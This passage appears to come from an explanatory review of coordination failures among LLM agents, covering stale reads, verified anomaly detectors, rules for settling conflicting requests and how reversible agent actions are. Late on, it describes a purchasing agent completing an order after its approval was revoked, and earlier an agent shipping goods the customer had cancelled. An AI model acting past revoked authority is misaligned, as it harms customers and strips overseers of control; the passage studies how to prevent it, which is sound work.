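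These figures cover only activity visible to the server. Within a single step, the log captured 26.1% of the documents agents referred to, because the rest came from earlier in the conversation. Keeping the log for a whole session captures more, but Khan says this still covers less than 70% of genuine reads.

The check can also preserve contradictions. When several agents wrote to one shared document, the result contained contradictions in every run with S-Bus and in 85.6% of runs without it. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, even conflicting ones, while ordinary saving let some overwrite others. S-Bus therefore suits agents that each write their own document and only read the other agents' documents.

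An agent can also follow another agent's plan after the information behind it has changed. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that writes a plan to ship an order just before the customer cancels the order. A second agent loads the latest plan and the latest order, and ships the goods anyway. S-Bus's check found none of 30 such conflicts, because the second agent had read the current version of everything. When the check also received the versions that the first agent had used to write the plan, it found all 30. The paper's own system, PlanFence, stores those versions with the plan and checks them just before an important action.

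### What the proofs cover

Khan proved that S-Bus's algorithm accepts a change only if every other document in the agent's log is still at the logged version. The proof doesn't cover the program that implements the algorithm, anything missing from the log, or whether the agents' documents make sense together.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, proved properties of the detection programs themselves, with computer-checked proofs. The detectors examine a record of what agents read and wrote, and look for four kinds of anomaly. In a travel booking, these could be:

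| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads that the trip is on 14 June. While it writes the booking, another agent moves the trip to 21 June, and the first agent books 14 June. |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a booking tool that someone removes before the agent calls it. |
| Causal cascade | An agent keeps a hotel booking that it based on a flight booking the system has since undone. |
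| Tool-effect reordering | An agent sends a cancellation and then a new booking, but the system carries them out in the opposite order. |

Khan proved that the detector reports stale generation, phantom tools and reordering exactly when the record meets their formal definitions. An ordinary record may not show which actions depended on which, so the cascade detector uses a looser definition. It catches every real cascade in the record but can also flag harmless cases, such as an agent reading a value that was there from the start.

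Khan also proved that three working programs for managing shared data prevent stale generation, although one of them does so only if every operation writes something. There are proofs for programs that prevent the other three anomalies, but Khan has tested only one of these programs, the one that prevents cascades, on sessions with real models. All the proofs assume that the proof checker is correct and that the computer's locks behave as specified.

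The proofs don't establish that an anomaly did any harm. An agent may read an old date and still make the same decision it would have made with the new one. Khan found that the newer information would have changed between 0% and 100% of decisions, depending on the agent's role. The proofs also can't make detection timely. A detector that examines a finished record will find the booking for 14 June only after the agent has made it.

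### Choosing between incompatible requests

When two agents request the same thing at once, the system needs a rule for deciding who gets it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, compared five rules using simple scripted agents that moved around a grid. In one task, six agents had to get through a doorway. In another, four agents had to visit the same spot and return home. The agents had the same goals and the same method of choosing their moves under every rule:

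| Rule | Reached their goal through the doorway | Visited the spot and got home |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all competing requests | 31.25% | 0% |
| Process requests one by one | 89.58% | 100% |
| Use a fixed ranking | 91.67% | 100% |
| Draw random tickets | 90.28% | 100% |
| Rotate the ranking | 88.89% | 100% |

None of the five rules put two agents in the same place, so a test that only checked for conflicts would have rated them equally. Rejecting every competing request prevented conflicts by keeping most agents from making progress. If two airlines requested a hotel's last room, this rule would reject both requests and leave the room empty.

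Processing requests one by one can also make the result depend on the order in which they arrive. When Chen, Ye and colleagues submitted the same six requests in all 720 possible orders, this rule produced four different results in a case where agents competed for a space. The other rules produced one result each, given fixed rankings and tickets. Under the one-by-one rule, an airline could therefore lose a room because its model took longer to answer. A fixed ranking avoids this but can favour the same airline every time.

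The size of the effect for LLM agents is still unknown. Chen, Ye and colleagues also examined 5,379 actions that LLM agents had proposed in earlier simulations. Only 150 were moves, and no two agents had made valid requests for the same space, so every rule gave the same result.

### What can still be undone

The value of finding a conflict late depends on what the agents have already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four kinds, which for the hotel might look like this:

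| Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up how many rooms are free |
| Reversible | Marking a room as taken in the hotel's own calendar |
| Compensable, with no exact reversal | Charging Alder, which the hotel can later refund |
| Irreversible | Telling Birch what Alder paid |

Which kind an action belongs to depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The calendar entry meets these conditions until Alder receives a confirmation and stops looking for other rooms. A refund returns Alder's money but doesn't provide rooms for its passengers. Shipping goods can also fall under different kinds, since a courier may be able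 to bring back a parcel but not food that the customer has eaten.

Actions are hard to sort reliably by recoverability. Waghmare and Sufi assigned 536 tools to five classes and put 115 in the least recoverable one. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter.

Undoing a change can also damage later work. If the hotel restored yesterday's copy of its calendar to remove one mistaken booking, it would delete every booking made since. Waghmare and Sufi observed this with files, where restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits stayed unmerged until someone resolved them.

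Payments and messages need particular care because they affect systems that the agent doesn't control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a compensating action can itself fail, and that restarting an agent from a saved state can repeat actions it has already taken. For example, an agent might pay the same invoice twice unless it keeps a separate record of the first payment. In research on long-running agents, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

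A cancellation request is also weak evidence that an order was cancelled. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a purchasing agent that completes an order after learning that its approval has been revoked. To establish that the agent has corrected this, an auditor needs to know that the cancellation succeeded in time and remained in effect. Their system can block such an order before it is sent, but one already sent needs a separate remedy.

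The safest course is to leave irreversible actions until last. CoAgent holds back payments and outgoing emails until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, which adds some delay. This works only for agents it manages, so it would not help if a customer outside the system cancelled an order. PlanFence can check for such a cancellation just before shipping, but an order cancelled in the short gap between its last check and the shipment would still go out.
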